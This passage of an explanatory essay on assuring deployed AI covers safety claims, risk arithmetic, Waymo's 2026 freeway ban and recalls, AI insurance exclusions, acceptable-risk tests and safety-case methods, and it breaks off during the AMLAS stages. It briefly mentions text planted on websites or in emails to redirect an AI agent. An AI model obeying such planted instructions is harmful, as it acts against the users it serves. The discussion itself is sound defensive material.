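# Assurance methods for the safety and security of deployed AI systems

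## What it means to assure an AI system

Assurance means using evidence and argument to give people who rely on a system justified confidence in a stated claim about it. Engineers developed the practice for machines whose failures can kill, such as aircraft and nuclear plants. Regulators want to see why the manufacturer is confident in such a machine before the public has to depend on it. Software that steers cars, drafts hospital records or books travel for users now needs assurance too. However, much of the older practice depends on having instructions that a programmer wrote, and this software gets part of its behaviour from training on data instead.

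### A claim and the grounds for it

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the international vocabulary standard for the field, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds. Calling a system "assured" is therefore incomplete unless the claim is named. A claim is a true-or-false statement that specifies a property of the system, the limits within which that property must stay, the uncertainty that remains, and how long and under which conditions the claim holds. For example, the operator of a driverless shuttle bus might claim with 95% confidence that version 4 of the shuttle will injure pedestrians less often than once in ten million trips. The claim would hold for twelve months after approval, on the campus roads that the operator has mapped, in daylight and below 30 kilometres an hour.

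The operating conditions of such a claim are the places, users, inputs and tasks it covers. (The vehicle industry calls these the "operational design domain".) The shuttle may drive well at night, but nobody has given grounds for thinking so. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the US Defense Department's principles for AI, includes this restriction in its main claim that the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks "while operating within its defined scope".

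Evidence is the data the argument refers to, such as the results of tests, inspections, simulations or audits. The argument is the reasoning that connects the data to the claim, and people leave it out more often than the data. Suppose the shuttle's developer reports two million simulated trips without a collision. That supports the claim only if the simulated pedestrians behave like the ones on the campus and the simulated software is the version on the road. ISO/IEC/IEEE distinguish two ways an argument can fail. An argument is invalid if its conclusion could be false even when all its premises are true, and valid but unsound if the reasoning holds but a premise is false. If the simulated pedestrians were unrealistic, the argument would be unsound, and a reader who looked only at the number of trips would miss the false premise. A safety case is a document that sets out the whole argument,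 largely to expose such premises.

The last part is someone who relies on the result. The more people depend on a system, the stronger the grounds they can demand, but they depend on it in different ways. An insurer can accept a rate of injuries that it can price, while a passenger wants to know whether the next trip will be safe. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the British industry body techUK, reports that investors now ask for assurance evidence before they commit money, that insurers weigh it when they decide on cover, and that buyers are beginning to treat AI governance as a contractual duty.

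Confidence also has to be justified, and advertising can raise confidence without giving people good reason for it. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* describes assurance as a way to "measure, evaluate and communicate" how far an AI system deserves trust, and of these three activities, only measuring and evaluating can lower confidence. Japanese has separate words for being safe (*anzen*) and feeling at ease (*anshin*).

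The people who rely on an assessment seldom carry it out. In a first-party assessment, the organisation that makes or supplies a system examines it itself. In a second-party assessment, a buyer or user does so, as when a hospital tests a transcription tool before signing the contract. A third party is independent of both. BSI, the British standards body, notes that any of the three may carry out conformity assessment, which means showing that a product fulfils specified requirements. Because the labels describe relationships, the same hospital is a second party in relation to its supplier but a first party in relation to its patients, for whom it is assessing its own work. Independent assessors also have a disadvantage, since the developer usually knows most about how the system fails.

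### Hazard, harm and risk

Harm is injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under the conditions in which people use it. The shuttle moving while its software cannot detect people ahead is a hazard, even on an empty road. If the shuttle then hits someone and breaks their leg, the injury is the harm. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for committees that write safety standards, defines a hazard slightly more broadly, as any potential source of harm.

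Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. ISO/IEC break the probability down further, into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. In a simple case one can multiply the three. Say a pedestrian steps out in front of the shuttle on one trip in 1,000, the software misses such a pedestrian once in 10,000 times, and half of the people it misses jump clear. The probability of a collision on any one trip is then

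1/1,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/2 = 1/20,000,000,

which is inside the limit of one in ten million. Now move the shuttle to a road beside a school, where somebody steps out on one trip in ten. The software is the same, down to the last digit, and its error rate has not changed. The probability of a collision is now one in 200,000.

Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, whatever the cause. The public often mistakenly takes it to mean the absence of risk, so ISO/IEC advise against using "safe" as a bare adjective and prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". Residual risk, the risk that remains after all protective measures, is never zero. Somebody has to judge whether it is low enough, because this cannot be determined by the arithmetic above.

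### Safety, security and reliability

Security and reliability are often mistaken for safety. Security is the protection of a system and its data against people who try to misuse, alter or steal them. *Standardization Trends on Safety and Trustworthiness Technology for Advanced AI* (2024) defines reliability as the property of "maintaining a specified function and performance" under prescribed conditions.

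A system can be reliable but unsafe. MCAS, a piece of flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. On two flights, in 2018 and 2019, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS responded as its designers had specified, repeatedly pushing the nose down until the aircraft crashed. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) counts these crashes among the accidents in which components met their requirements but the system still failed. The aircraft as a whole was not fully reliable, because a sensor broke, but the software was, and making it more reliable would not have saved anyone.

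A system can be safe but insecure. An example could be a program that sorts old X-ray images for a research archive and has no part in anyone's treatment. If a flaw lets an outsider copy the patients' records, security has failed, but nobody has suffered injury or property damage. Once doctors consult the archive, an intruder who can alter an image can cause a wrong operation, and the same flaw becomes a safety problem.

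In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's software, which protects computers against intruders, crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Although this was a security product, the crash was a failure of reliability under the definition given above, because security failures involve deliberate action and no attacker took part. Some people would still call it a security failure, because the usual definition of information security includes keeping information available.

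English has separate words for safety and security, but many other languages have only one, according to the entry for *safety* (2013) in Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission. Chinese engineers write both as *anquan*, and Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "not all *anquan* is the same"), shows how this can make an assessment go wrong. For example, the developer of an automated vehicle claims to have a countermeasure for every hazardous scenario it has identified. An attacker then bypasses the signature check on software updates and installs an update that changes a threshold in the perception software. This security attack defeats the developer's safety claim. Reviewers whose documents call everything an *anquan* problem may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete, and not ask for an analysis of likely attackers or evidence that the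 signature check works. Zhao proposes a different word, *anbao*, for security.

The English words are less settled than this suggests. Zhao notes that the British government founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with national security and criminal misuse at the centre of its work. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Business Demonstration Project to Promote AI Utilization through AI Safety Evaluation* (2025) quotes the official Japanese definition of "AI safety", which also covers fairness, privacy, security and transparency. A supplier who announces that a product has passed a "safety evaluation" may mean any of several properties, which is one more reason to ask the supplier to state the specific claim.

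### The model and the system around it

A model is the trained part of an AI system. It consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and the program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The system is everything that people deploy, including the sensors, the ordinary software, the deployer's instructions to the model, the tools the model can operate, and the staff and procedures its use depends on. In the shuttle example, the risk rose a hundredfold while the model stayed the same, so no study of the model alone could have established that the shuttle was safe.

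Aviation has worked on this principle for decades. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. The principle is hard to apply to general-purpose models because their developers sell them as components for unknown uses, and so cannot describe the surroundings or work out the hazards. Whoever builds the application has to do that work, but knows little about the model.

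*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) concludes that engineers should give up trying to make "safe AI" and aim for the "safe use of AI". The case for this is good when the purpose is known and plenty of conventional engineering surrounds the model, as in a car or a warehouse. It is less clear for hazards that come from what a model can do when it works well, such as helping an attacker find software vulnerabilities, which the paper also mentions. Every product built on a model with that ability inherits it, so an analysis that starts with the individual product addresses the hazard late. Some claims about models therefore seem necessary, though they cannot replace claims about systems.

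### What ordinary assurance relies on

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the older approach with an autopilot. Engineers begin by describing its environment: the airframe, the weather, the crew, and the sensors and their failure rates. They state what the autopilot must achieve there, such as keeping the aircraft within a certain altitude range, without yet deciding how. Then they look for circumstances that could lead to harm, such as the nose pitching down without a command, and write safety requirements to guard against them. The worst failures must be so unlikely that engineers expect none in the lifetime of all aircraft of that type.

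Two kinds of checking follow, validation and verification, and people often confuse them. Validation checks whether a system that meets its specification would do what its users and others affected need. Here that mainly means checking that the safety requirements address every hazard. Engineers often have to start again after this check, because a safeguard can create new hazards. For example, a fire-suppression unit in the electronics bay removes one hazard but introduces others if it fails. Verification checks whether the system, as built, meets the specification. A system can pass verification and still fail validation, as MCAS would, because the specification itself can be inadequate.

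Bloomfield and Rushby trace every modern aircraft accident to a failure of validation, in which engineers misunderstood or left out something about the world, and none to a failure of verification. The verification methods behind this record are mostly simple, such as reading and testing code, but they are carried out slowly and at great expense. They rely on four things that engineers of ordinary systems nearly always have: a written specification, a design they can trace from each requirement to the code that fulfils it, parts they can inspect, and a version that doesn't change while they examine it.

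### Why learned systems break the recipe

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Bloomfield and Rushby use the crash to illustrate the trouble with neural networks, which most AI systems now contain. The car's sensors had detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact, but the perception software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the tracking software discarded her earlier positions, so for most of those seconds it failed to predict that she was walking into the car's path.

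No one can write a specification that defines a pedestrian in terms of camera pixels and laser reflections, so developers use labelled examples instead. If few of these examples show a person walking a bicycle across an open road, the developers have not specified that the network should recognise such people, even though no one decided that it should ignore them. Verification then has no firm specification to check the network against.

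Tracing the design does not work for a neural network either. In ordinary code, an engineer can trace the requirement to yield to pedestrians to particular lines, and can also find lines that serve no requirement. In a network, each weight contributes to many decisions, and no single weight is dedicated to bicycles. The developer can print out every weight, but an engineer cannot tell from the printout what the network will do with a scene that nobody has tried. Bloomfield and Rushby write that traditional software can be assured "because we know exactly how it works", and they would have engineers treat learned components as untrusted black boxes.

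The assumption of a fixed version holds best, because a developer can freeze a trained network. But retraining the network to fix a fault shifts weights throughout it, so correcting how it classifies people with bicycles may also change how it classifies motorcycles. Tests of the old version therefore no longer fully apply to the new one.

Some of the failures at Tempe had causes other than learning. People had chosen to have the system discard the object's earlier positions, and the safety driver was looking away from the road. The car might have braked in time if the tracker had kept those positions however the object was classified. Some classification errors by the network were probably unavoidable, but they did not have to lead to a collision.

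An agent with tools is a system in which a language model can carry out a series of actions through other software, such as pressing buttons on a web page or running programs. If a user asks one to book a cheap trip to a conference in Osaka, a fare that is €40 lower but non-refundable, with a night in an airport, satisfies the request as written, but it is unclear whether that result is correct. Bloomfield and Rushby remark that correctness is hard to specify or check for such tasks, and that people judge the result by "I know it when I see it".

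Engineers designed the car's sequence from perception to braking. But the agent puts its steps together during the task, partly from text it finds on the way, so there is no design to trace for the booking it makes. Several of the parts belong to third parties. The deployer cannot inspect the airline's website, which may even contain text planted to redirect the agent. The parts also change, because the airline rearranges its pages and the model's supplier may replace it with a newer one. The ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary standard expressly excludes services that are operated and managed on an ongoing basis, which is how many customers now obtain a model.

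Bloomfield and Rushby propose treating the model as untrusted and checking its outputs from outside. In a car, conventional software can do some of that checking. For systems that are little more than a language model, they concede that the checker will probably contain AI too, so it will also need to be assured.

### What each kind of evidence contributes

*Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) lists the sources of support for a claim: the design, the development process, prior experience, testing and formal analysis. Knowledge of the design is the most valuable when engineers can get it, because it gives them reasons to expect good behaviour in untested situations. In systems with learned components, they can mostly get this knowledge only for the structure around the model, such as a speed limiter that works regardless of the network's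 output.

Testing shows what a system did on the inputs the testers chose, and applying the result to all other inputs requires an argument. In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail. One success can refute a claim about the system, but how strongly a lack of success supports the claim depends on the skill and time of those who tried. Formal analysis uses mathematical proof to cover every case within a mathematical description of the system. It requires a property that somebody can write down, and its conclusions hold for the real system only as far as the description matches it.

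Records of the development process can show who labelled the data and which version went through which test. They are indirect evidence for the claim, since careful people sometimes build bad systems. Experience in use is the only source that includes circumstances nobody thought of, but it arrives after people have been exposed to the risk, and it concerns the version and setting it came from. When inspecting the inside of a model provides so little evidence, assurance depends mostly on tests and experience in use, both of which are samples. The sample size needed depends on how rare the harm must be, and so on how much risk people will accept.

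## The risks that limit deployment and how much risk is acceptable

Whether an organisation deploys an AI system and keeps using it depends on how much risk people will accept. Four things stop or slow deployment: the system may malfunction and hurt someone, an attacker may abuse it, nobody may know who will pay for the damage, or its intended users may not trust it. Stronger evidence of safety helps with some of these obstacles much more than with others.

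### Harm from malfunction

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred the robotaxi company Waymo from every freeway in the state. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101 six days earlier. In a separate incident in San Francisco, another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, but its cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets. The company says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so the DMV acted on a hazard before it caused harm.

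Waymo had already paused freeway rides after similar incidents in May. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes the recall that followed in June. The cars began returning to freeways in July with updated software, but they kept entering construction zones "despite a prior restriction and corrective actions", according to the DMV statement in Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026).

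On 20 November Waymo announced two more recalls (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Each appears to apply to the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes, where Waymo counted eleven incidents between 1 October and 9 November. The remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns cars that do not stay stopped when a police officer signals by hand. Waymo had no fix for that by the end of the month.

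The DMV will lift the ban once Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo therefore needs both a fix and evidence that it works, and the summer's update gives the DMV good reason to demand strong evidence.

### Harm from attack and misuse

People can cause harm with a system that works exactly as its designers intended, so a good reliability record gives little assurance against misuse. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) reports a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, of 600 people who decide on insurance for companies in the US, China, the UK, Japan, France and Germany. They most often named cybersecurity as a top concern with generative AI (AI that produces text, images, code and the like), and more than half worried about hacking, data breaches or malicious AI-generated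 attacks. Liability for harm to customers or partners came second, and business disruption third.

In the record of actual harm, however, companies that merely use AI hardly appear so far, according to a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits reported in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026). A company cannot protect itself from deepfakes (faked images, voices or videos of real people) by declining to adopt AI, because criminals use their own. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2024 case in which fraudsters cloned a finance chief's face and voice for a video conference and obtained $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. Declining to adopt AI does protect a company from attacks on its own AI systems, such as hidden instructions in an email that an agent reads.

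### Liability and insurance

Until recently, ordinary business insurance covered many losses involving AI because the policies did not mention it. Lawyers call this "silent AI", and *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how insurers are ending it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American liability policies, introduced optional clauses that exclude injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has a broader clause for policies that cover company directors and professional errors. It excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" (quoted in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*).

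Nobody seems to know how many insurers have adopted the standard clauses. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a founder of Testudo, which sells AI cover and would have benefited from wide adoption, who expected 95% of insurers to adopt them immediately. In July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write the clauses, still had no count, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The scope of the clauses is also unclear. They define generative AI as a trained system able to create "content or responses", and lawyers could dispute whether a car's perception software does that. No leading court case has yet settled how to read them.

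AI is difficult to insure because many losses can occur at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system on a production line that passes a whole defective run, leading to thousands of identical claims rather than one bad unit. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a one in 1,000 chance per year of losing €100,000 to a faulty AI system. If the systems fail independently, the insurer pays about ten claims a year, or €1 million, and can set its premiums to match. If all the customers use the same model and it fails for everyone at once, the long-run average is still €1 million a year, but the insurer has to pay €1 billion in one go about once in a thousand years.

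Leung and colleagues found no product that publicly offers cover for this kind of accumulation, although cover for single failures does exist. They compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusion clauses, and were able to classify 461 combinations from public materials. Of these, 52.7% were claims of cover, 19.7% were exclusions, and the rest were silent or ambiguous. They treat the 52.7% as an upper bound because they counted promises in brochures as cover. In a survey by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, one in five insurance professionals said that a client had suffered an AI-related loss in the previous year, and insurance had fully covered just over half of those losses.

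### Why organisations and the public hold back

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks firms that have considered AI why they do not use it. BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* gives the 2025 answers for firms with ten or more staff: 70.3% cited a lack of relevant expertise, 53.6% cited unclear legal consequences, and 52.7% cited concerns about breaching data protection and privacy. Only 17.8% said AI would not be useful. AI World adds that 38.4% thought the costs were too high.

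The percentages are high partly because they are shares of a small group. Euronews (2026) reports an analysis of Eurostat data that covers all businesses, and of these only 7.95% cite privacy concerns and 7.51% legal uncertainty. Dividing one set of figures by the other suggests that only about one firm in seven had considered AI and decided against it. Another 20% used AI in 2025, up from 8.1% in 2023, according to Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). The remaining firms, roughly two thirds, had apparently never considered AI, and the survey of reasons doesn't cover them. Some may see AI as irrelevant to their operations, a view that research summarised in Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) found to be more common among smaller firms.

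Distrust is harder to isolate, because someone who worries about privacy may distrust the supplier, the technology or the law. In Germany and France, Jia and colleagues found that scepticism among employees or customers was a top barrier to adoption. Eurostat reports that 32.7% of people in the EU had used generative AI in the previous three months, but this figure doesn't show why the others hadn't. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that people expect robots to be better than humans, so driving as well as a human may not be enough to persuade passengers. He also thinks companies would earn more trust by being open about their cars' limitations and dependence on remote staff.

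### Which barriers better assurance could remove

The barrier firms name most often is a lack of skills, which assurance mostly can't fix because testing an AI system doesn't teach people to run it. Assurance may even make deployment harder at first, since it costs money and needs some of the same scarce experts. It also doesn't help a firm whose existing equipment won't work with the software.

Assurance could do more about privacy, if a supplier can show by test and inspection that customers' data stay where they should. It can only partly reduce legal uncertainty. A company with good records can show a court that it took care, but only legislators and courts can settle who is liable. An insurer that examines a customer's AI systems before offering cover knows more about that customer's risk, as Jia and colleagues note. This doesn't solve the problem of shared models, because when even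 a well-tested model fails, it fails for all its users at once. Assurance ought to remove distrust only where it is mistaken.

### What makes a risk acceptable

In the ISO/IEC guide for writers of safety standards, "acceptable risk" and "tolerable risk" both mean the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Acceptable risk therefore differs between uses and can change over time. In practice, somebody with authority, such as a legislature, a regulator or a hospital's board, has to turn those values into a rule. The public's behaviour is a poor substitute for such a rule, because people may refuse a system well within it or use one far outside it.

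British safety law requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Whoever creates a risk has to keep adding protective measures until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Regulators usually also set an upper limit on risk that must be met whatever the cost.

A second rule requires a new system to be at least as good as the one it replaces, and French railway engineers have long used a version of it. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead compares the system with "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is stricter because the record of actual drivers includes people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Finally, an authority can set an absolute numerical limit, such as one injury per ten million trips.

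### One shuttle service under four tests

Suppose a town wants to replace its minibuses with driverless shuttles. The minibuses make 20 million trips a year and seriously injure 40 people, two of whom use wheelchairs. The town estimates from crash records that careful drivers would seriously injure 15 people a year. The best estimate for the shuttles is 18, but six of those would be wheelchair users, because the shuttles' sensors sit high on the roof and sometimes miss people low down. The town has also set a limit of one serious injury per million trips, which allows 20 a year.

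The supplier could add sensors near the ground for €3 million a year. These would prevent five injuries, three of them to wheelchair users, at €600,000 per injury prevented. The town values preventing a serious injury at €500,000 and considers a cost above €1.5 million, three times that value, grossly disproportionate. The extra sensors are therefore reasonably practicable. Lowering the top speed as well would prevent three more injuries but cost €9 million in longer journeys, or €3 million per injury, so the rule does not require it.

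| Test | Most injuries allowed per year | Shuttle as offered | Shuttle with low sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable | No fixed number | Fails | Passes |
| At least as good as the minibuses, whole town | 40 | Passes (18) | Passes (13) |
| At least as good as the minibuses, wheelchair users | 2 | Fails (6) | Fails (3) |
| At least as good as a careful driver | 15 | Fails (18) | Passes (13) |
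| Numerical limit | 20 | Passes (18) | Passes (13) |

A supplier could truthfully say that the shuttle as offered more than halves injuries and meets the town's limit. The town could correctly object that it is worse than a careful driver and lacks an affordable protection. If the sensors cost €10 million instead, they would no longer be reasonably practicable, so the shuttle would pass that test with 18 injuries. It would still fail the comparison with a careful driver.

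The average does not show that the shuttle increases the risk to wheelchair users. If there are 10,000 of them, the shuttle as offered raises each one's yearly risk from one in 5,000 to about one in 1,700, while everyone else's falls by more than two thirds. Even with the extra sensors, wheelchair users face a risk 50% higher than with the minibuses. The town's numerical limit does not prevent this increase because it applies per trip. A yearly limit of one in 2,000 for each member of any group would have ruled out the shuttle as offered but allowed it with the sensors.

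### Should a system safer than people be deployed at once?

Some people think that the comparison with existing practice settles the matter. eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025) reports on the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin's analysis of Waymo's data, which presents driverless cars as a public health breakthrough. Written out, the argument for immediate deployment needs three premises:

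1. The system would cause less harm in total than people doing the same work.
2. Delay would leave people doing the work, and no other available option would reduce the harm further.
3. When one available option causes less total harm than the others, those who decide ought to choose it.

They should therefore deploy the system now. In the invented town, each year of delay leads to 22 more serious injuries, and anyone who argues for waiting has to justify them.

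Critics can attack the second premise by comparing the shuttles with a different alternative. *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (Fitzgerald, 2026) argues that human driving is a low standard, and cites an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers. Fitzgerald would rather cities invested in transit. A supporter can reply that a city may do both, and that a new tram line takes years. The choice of alternative also affects the first premise. If the shuttles were convenient enough to attract people who used to walk, and trips rose from 20 to 50 million, the same injury rate would mean 45 injuries a year, more than the minibuses cause.

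Objections about distribution concern the third premise. A wheelchair user may fairly ask why she should bear a higher risk so that others can bear a lower one. Waymo's record is also uneven. Lewinsky reports in *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* that Austin was the exception to a much lower crash rate across four cities. The usual reply is that the existing distribution is no fairer, since nobody chose it, and that keeping it means more injuries overall. That reply has some force when the only choice is between the minibuses and the shuttle, but very little when the supplier could prevent an injury for €600,000 and has not done so. The objection is therefore a better reason to require the sensors than to keep the minibuses.

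New kinds of failure cast doubt on the first premise, because an average from past trips may leave out an event that has not happened yet. A faulty update affects every shuttle, whereas a careless minibus driver endangers only the people near one minibus. If such an update had a one in 100 chance per year of injuring 500 people, it would add five injuries to the yearly average and bring it to 23, which is still far below 40 but now exceeds the town's limit of 20. Supporters answer that uniformity makes faults easier to correct, since one update can repair the whole fleet, whereas each human driver must learn separately. Waymo's experience between June and November weakens this answer but does not refute it, because the incidents recurred even though the company could send a correction to all its cars.

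The estimate may also be wrong. Reimer points out that Waymo keeps changing its vehicles and software, so many of the miles in its record come from versions no longer in use. Suppose the town thinks there is a 70% chance that the shuttles would injure 18 people a year and a 30% chance that the true figure is 60. The expected number is 30.6, which is 9.4 fewer than with the minibuses, so this uncertainty alone is not a reason to reject the shuttles. But the town could run shuttles on a quarter of its routes for a year and expand only if the results are good. If a year is enough to tell which figure is right, this plan would prevent an expected 64 injuries over five years. Replacing every minibus at once would prevent 47 if the town could not switch back during that time, and 71 if it could switch back after the first year.

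The case for deploying "at once" depends heavily on how easily people can reverse the decision. California withdrew Waymo's permission to drive on freeways within a week of the incidents and let its service on ordinary streets continue. A town that had sold its minibuses and dismissed the drivers could not reverse its decision so quickly.

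## Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The developer or operator writes it to show that the system stays within the level of risk an authority has decided to accept, and a regulator or another reviewer decides whether it is convincing. Engineers often use the term "assurance case" for an argument with the same structure about security or some other property.

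### Origins in nuclear power, offshore oil and rail

Britain developed safety cases for industries in which a single accident could kill many people. After a reactor fire at Windscale spread radioactive material over the surrounding farmland in 1957, Parliament introduced licences for commercial nuclear sites, and operators had to justify the safety of their plants in writing. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that every operator submit a safety case to the regulator, and the government made this a legal duty in 1992. The older rules had prescribed particular equipment and procedures, so a platform could comply even if nobody had analysed how a fire would spread or how the crew would escape.

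Britain required railway companies to produce safety cases from 1994, when privatisation divided the network among firms that depended on each other's precautions. It dropped the requirement in 2006 and now certifies the companies' safety management systems, which are their procedures for finding and controlling risks.

Safety cases suit new technology because the regulator does not have to know in advance which design is right. The engineering company HORIBA MIRA studied low-speed automated vehicles for the British government, with partners that included the University of York. Its *MIRA AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) recommends safety case reports over a prescriptive approval scheme because the technology is changing quickly and has no standard assurance method. The disadvantage is that the regulator needs staff who can judge an argument, which is harder than checking a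 measurement.

### The parts of a case and two ways to draw it

The top claim names the system and the use for which it is supposed to be safe. The context defines the claim's terms, such as the route, the software version and the acceptable level of risk. A strategy divides a claim into smaller ones, for example one for each hazard. *The Open Safety Case Framework* (2024) describes how the writer keeps dividing these sub-claims until evidence directly supports each one. Assumptions are statements that the writer relies on without supporting them in the case. Writing them down lets a reviewer dispute them.

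Long arguments are hard to follow in prose, so engineers usually draw them. Tim Kelly and colleagues at York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s. In a GSN diagram, rectangles contain claims, called goals. Parallelograms contain strategies, circles contain evidence, ovals contain assumptions, and boxes with rounded ends contain context. Arrows run down from the top goal to the evidence. A diamond under a goal marks an argument the writer has not finished.

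The London consultancy Adelard developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), whose only main elements are the three in its name. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a strategy may state only how a claim divides, such as "take each hazard in turn". A CAE argument should also explain why the parts are sufficient, for instance because the list of hazards is complete. GSN has an optional element for this explanation. In either notation, writers can leave the explanation out and the diagram will still look complete.

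### A fragment of the shuttle's case

Suppose the operator of the campus shuttle claims that version 4 is acceptably safe on its route. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) lists hazards of such vehicles: collisions, hard braking, moving doors, electric shock, fire, and assaults or medical emergencies on board. A complete safety case would need a branch for each hazard. The table shows the branch about pedestrians.

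| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Version 4 of the shuttle is acceptably safe on the campus route |
| Context | Mapped campus roads, daylight, below 30 km/h, for twelve months. For pedestrians, "acceptably safe" means fewer than one injury in ten million trips |
| Strategy | Take each hazard in turn |
| Pedestrian claim | The shuttle injures a pedestrian less than once in ten million trips |
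| Strategy | Follow the events that lead to a collision and multiply their probabilities |
| Exposure claim | Somebody steps out in front of the shuttle on at most one trip in 1,000. Evidence: six months of video from the route |
| Detection claim | At 15 metres, the software misses at most one such person in 10,000. Evidence: 30,000 recorded crossings without a miss |
| Braking claim | The shuttle stops within 15 metres of detecting somebody. Evidence: brake tests |
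| Assumption | Half of the people whom the software misses get out of the way |

To support the detection claim, the developer recorded people crossing in front of human-driven shuttles and replayed the recordings through the software. With 95% confidence, 30,000 trials without a miss support an upper limit of one miss in 10,000, based on a standard statistical rule (three divided by the number of trials). The result is still one collision in 20 million trips, half the permitted number.

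### Two defeaters and their repair

A defeater is a reason to doubt a step in the argument, because a claim may be false or because the evidence, though accurate, may not support it.

A reviewer asks who the 30,000 people were and learns that only 60 of them used wheelchairs. The software detected all 60, but 60 successes support a limit of only one miss in 20. The assumption about getting out of the way is also doubtful for wheelchair users. If they make up one in 500 of the people who get in the shuttle's way, as they did in the recordings, the shuttle meets one on up to one trip in 500,000. If none of them can move aside in time, the probability of hitting one could be as high as

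1/500,000 × 1/20 = 1/10,000,000,

which uses up the whole limit before anyone counts the other pedestrians. The recordings do not show that the risk is this high, but they cannot rule it out.

To repair the argument, the developer adds a sensor near the ground that can trigger the brakes by itself, so the evidence about the existing software remains valid. The developer then pulls dummies in wheelchairs across a test track 3,000 times. If the shuttle detects every one, the developer can claim that it misses at most one in 1,000. The probability of hitting a wheelchair user then falls to one in 500 million trips, which brings the total within the limit. However, a wheelchair user who gets in the shuttle's way might still face up to 20 times the risk of someone on foot, and the operator has to say in the context whether that is acceptable. The new sensor may also trigger the brakes for litter,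 so the branch about hard braking needs new evidence.

Another reviewer visits the route and notices that delivery vans outside the library hide people until the shuttle is four metres away. At 30 km/h, the shuttle travels about four metres in the half second it takes to react, then nearly nine more as it brakes at a rate passengers can tolerate (4 metres per second squared). Even if the detection and braking claims are both true, the shuttle will still hit someone who steps out from behind a van, because both claims depend on a clear view of 15 metres.

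The operator can address this by making the shuttle slow to 10 km/h wherever something blocks its view of the kerb, since it can stop in about two and a half metres at that speed. Better detection would not fix the problem. The safety case needs a new sub-claim that the shuttle recognises blocked views and slows down for them, supported by tests. A rule that applied only outside the library would be easier to verify, but it would fail if a van parked elsewhere.

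### AMLAS: the argument for a learned component

The detection claim concerns a neural network. In 2021, Richard Hawkins and colleagues at York published Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method for assuring learned components. Each of its six stages produces records and part of the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).

1. **Scoping.** Engineers start from the safety requirements of the whole shuttle and decide which of them the network must meet. Here it must detect people at 15 metres and miss at most one in 10,000.
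2. **Requirements.** They translate this into properties that they can measure. Some concern performance, such as how accurately the network locates a person. Others concern robustness, such as detecting people in low sun, in rain or half hidden by a hedge. People who know the route check that the list is adequate.
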